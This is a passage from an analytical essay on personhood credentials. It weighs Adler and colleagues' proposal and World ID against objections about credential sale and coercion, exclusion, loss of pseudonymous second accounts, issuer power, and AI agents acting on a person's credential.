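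The credential in the third premise lets a site limit accounts per credential, not per person, so Ines may be able to open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. Adler and colleagues accept this so that people can choose between issuers, which is a reasonable trade-off for a discussion forum. In an election decided by 2% of the vote, a minority with three credentials each could change the result, so the organiser would have to accept only one issuer or check for duplicates between issuers.

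The fourth premise is the weakest as a general claim. Requiring a phone number, which costs an attacker $2, is enough to protect many review sites, and anonymous rate-limited tokens reveal even less about a visitor. The premise is much stronger where a small number of extra identities would matter and people have good reason not to give their names, as in a consultation on police misconduct. Adler and colleagues worry that without personhood credentials, institutions will demand identity documents from everyone. But a service could demand both a credential and identity documents, and they leave open whether the law should prevent that.

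Two of the paper's three lead authors were at OpenAI and the third was at Microsoft. Both companies sell AI agents, so they have an interest in websites admitting agents that a real person vouches for. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* makes a similar but sharper complaint about Altman's project, saying that the project turned to distinguishing humans from AI once AI had become fashionable. These motives are a reason to look carefully at who would issue the credentials, but they don't refute any of the premises.

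### Sale, theft and coercion

People can sell their personhood credentials, since a credential that is useful to its holder is also useful to a buyer. Suppose a lobbyist wants to add 2,000 false responses to a consultation (the prices here are invented). Email accounts at 2 cents each would cost $40, while personhood credentials at $20 each would cost $40,000. The lobbyist would also have to pay again for the next consultation if the credentials had expired.

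Adler and colleagues argue that supply would be limited and that people would be reluctant to sell the only credential they have. How reluctant they are depends on how much they use it. Somebody who enrolled for a payment and never opened the app again gives up nothing by selling. Renting is even easier, because the owner can lend the credential for a single vote and get it back. If a service doesn't limit how many accounts each credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to software. With such a limit, a farm needs a new person for every few accounts, which makes it much more expensive to run than a CAPTCHA farm.

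According to Dock's *Inside World ID*, World wants its ID to be hard to share, with any sharing done through explicit delegation. A phone can require a fingerprint or face scan before each use, which stops a thief who has only the phone, but not an owner who is paid to approve someone else's use of the ID.

It also doesn't stop someone who can threaten the owner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, raised this problem in his 2025 essay *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" stands for zero-knowledge). A government or an employer could force people to reveal the secret behind their credential, which would expose all of their pseudonyms. In the toy example, anyone who learns that Ines's secret is 6 can calculate her pseudonyms, 8 and 4, and use them to find her forum account and her petition signature. Before she had the credential, she could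 have denied that either was hers.

Designers can keep the secret in a chip that won't export it, or require the service to take part in calculating each pseudonym. Either measure makes coercion harder, but an official standing next to Ines could still tell her to sign in to the forum and show the screen.

### Exclusion and the loss of a second account

Roughly 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and many have no official identification at all. Refugees may have trouble getting either. If websites required personhood credentials, some of these people would lose access to services they use today. Adler and colleagues reply that a credential could be easier to get than existing digital identification, and that services can keep it optional and use it only for extra features. However, optional schemes tend to become harder to avoid once most customers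 have joined. For example, if nine in ten posts on a forum carry a verified label, readers may dismiss the rest, including posts by real people who have no passport.

Some people will also be wrongly refused a credential, for example because of an eye injury or an error in a government register. Any system for billions of people needs someone to hear appeals, and that person will usually need to know who is appealing.

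Buterin's more original objection is that personhood credentials can make anonymity harder even for people who have them. Most people who want anonymity online get it by keeping several accounts. A nurse might use her real name for her professional profile and another account on the same site to complain about her hospital. If the site allows one account per person, she can't practically keep her professional profile and also speak anonymously, even though the credential hasn't revealed her name.

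Adler and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a site could allow each person three accounts with no visible connection between them. They also ask whether the law should guarantee a right to several pseudonymous accounts in some settings. Without such a right, the site decides, and a site that sells advertising may prefer a single complete profile of each customer.

Buterin prefers many kinds of identity with no dominant issuer. He argues that the cost of holding N identities should ideally rise with N², so that a person could afford a second account but not a fake crowd. If one identity costs $1, five cost $25 and a thousand cost $1 million. Several competing issuers roughly produce this effect, because someone may easily have a passport, a phone contract and an old email account, but a hundredth independent identity is very hard to find. He adds that this works only while no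 issuer comes close to covering everybody. Once one does, services can insist on that issuer's credential, which again limits each person to one identity. The multi-issuer system that Adler and colleagues prefer could therefore turn into the single-issuer system they warn against without anyone planning it.

### Power over the list

An issuer decides who counts as a person online. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could drop a service it disliked. An issuer can also cheat by adding keys that belong to nobody. This fraud is hard to detect because the privacy that protects Ines also makes a fake holder's proof look exactly like hers. An auditor could compare the length of the list with the number of people who enrolled, but couldn't pick out the false votes afterwards.

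Money complicates an issuer's motives, and Adler and colleagues mention cryptocurrency tokens in particular. World's ID for Zoom calls became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that its first partners included Pantera Capital, which had led a $52.5 million purchase of World's token in July, and Bain Capital, whose crypto arm had also bought the token. These firms may have a problem with deepfakes, but they also profit if World ID spreads, so their adoption is weak evidence that other companies need the ID. Torpey also describes World's plan to put Orbs in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan.

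Buterin's 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* sorted the dangers into privacy, accessibility, centralisation and security. He concluded that no method was best on all four, and favoured using biometrics to start a system and relying more on vouching in the long run. The public may also disagree about who should run such a system. In a small user study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some participants wanted a single issuer, preferably the government. Others wanted several, so that one could expose another's misuse of data.

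### Ines lends her credential to an agent

Ines joins a forum that allows one account per person, proves her personhood and lets her agent do the posting. Her proof is still true, since one real person holds the credential and she has only one account. But when another member writes a long reply about a bereavement, only her agent reads it.

Whether this matters depends on why the service required the credential and whether the agent is working for Ines or for someone who has rented her credential.

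| Use | Ines's own agent has the credential | A stranger has rented it |
|---|---|---|
| Four tickets per person | Works, since she still gets only four | A tout buys her four |
| One vote per person | Works as a count, if she chose how to vote | The renter gets her vote |
| A ban after abuse | Works, since she loses her access | Ines takes the ban and the renter moves on |
| A dating conversation | Fails | Fails |
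| A survey or an exam | Fails | Fails |

Quotas still work when an agent uses the credential, because they never required the person to be present. Adler and colleagues see the link between an agent and a person as a benefit in itself. A marketplace could refuse agents with no real person behind them and suspend the credential of someone whose agent cheats. This is weaker accountability than a court offers, because the credential doesn't name anyone and a fraud victim still doesn't know whom to sue.

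They also predict that agents not linked to a verified person will look suspicious, since honest owners have good reason to verify. That suspicion is justified only if honest owners can verify easily. As long as World ID covers only about two people in a thousand, a missing proof is almost no evidence about an agent's owner.

Voting is the most delicate of the uses that still work when agents act for people. If 300 of a club's 1,000 members let agents vote for them, the credential still limits each member to one vote. But if most of those agents run on the same AI model and their owners gave no instructions beyond "vote sensibly", one company's model may decide most of the 300 votes. The credential doesn't guarantee that those votes reflect separate opinions. Clubs that allow proxy voting sometimes cap the number of proxies one person may hold, but they couldn't use an anonymous credential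 to apply a similar cap to a model, because it wouldn't reveal which members had used the same one.

For dating, surveys and exams, the service has to check for a human while the activity is going on. World seems to accept this. Its new tools for banks combine the credential with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). A dating site could run these checks at random moments and treat a missed one as a sign that software had taken over. This would annoy people who were busy when a check arrived, and a passed check would confirm only that Ines was holding her phone at that moment. She could then go back to letting the agent write her messages.
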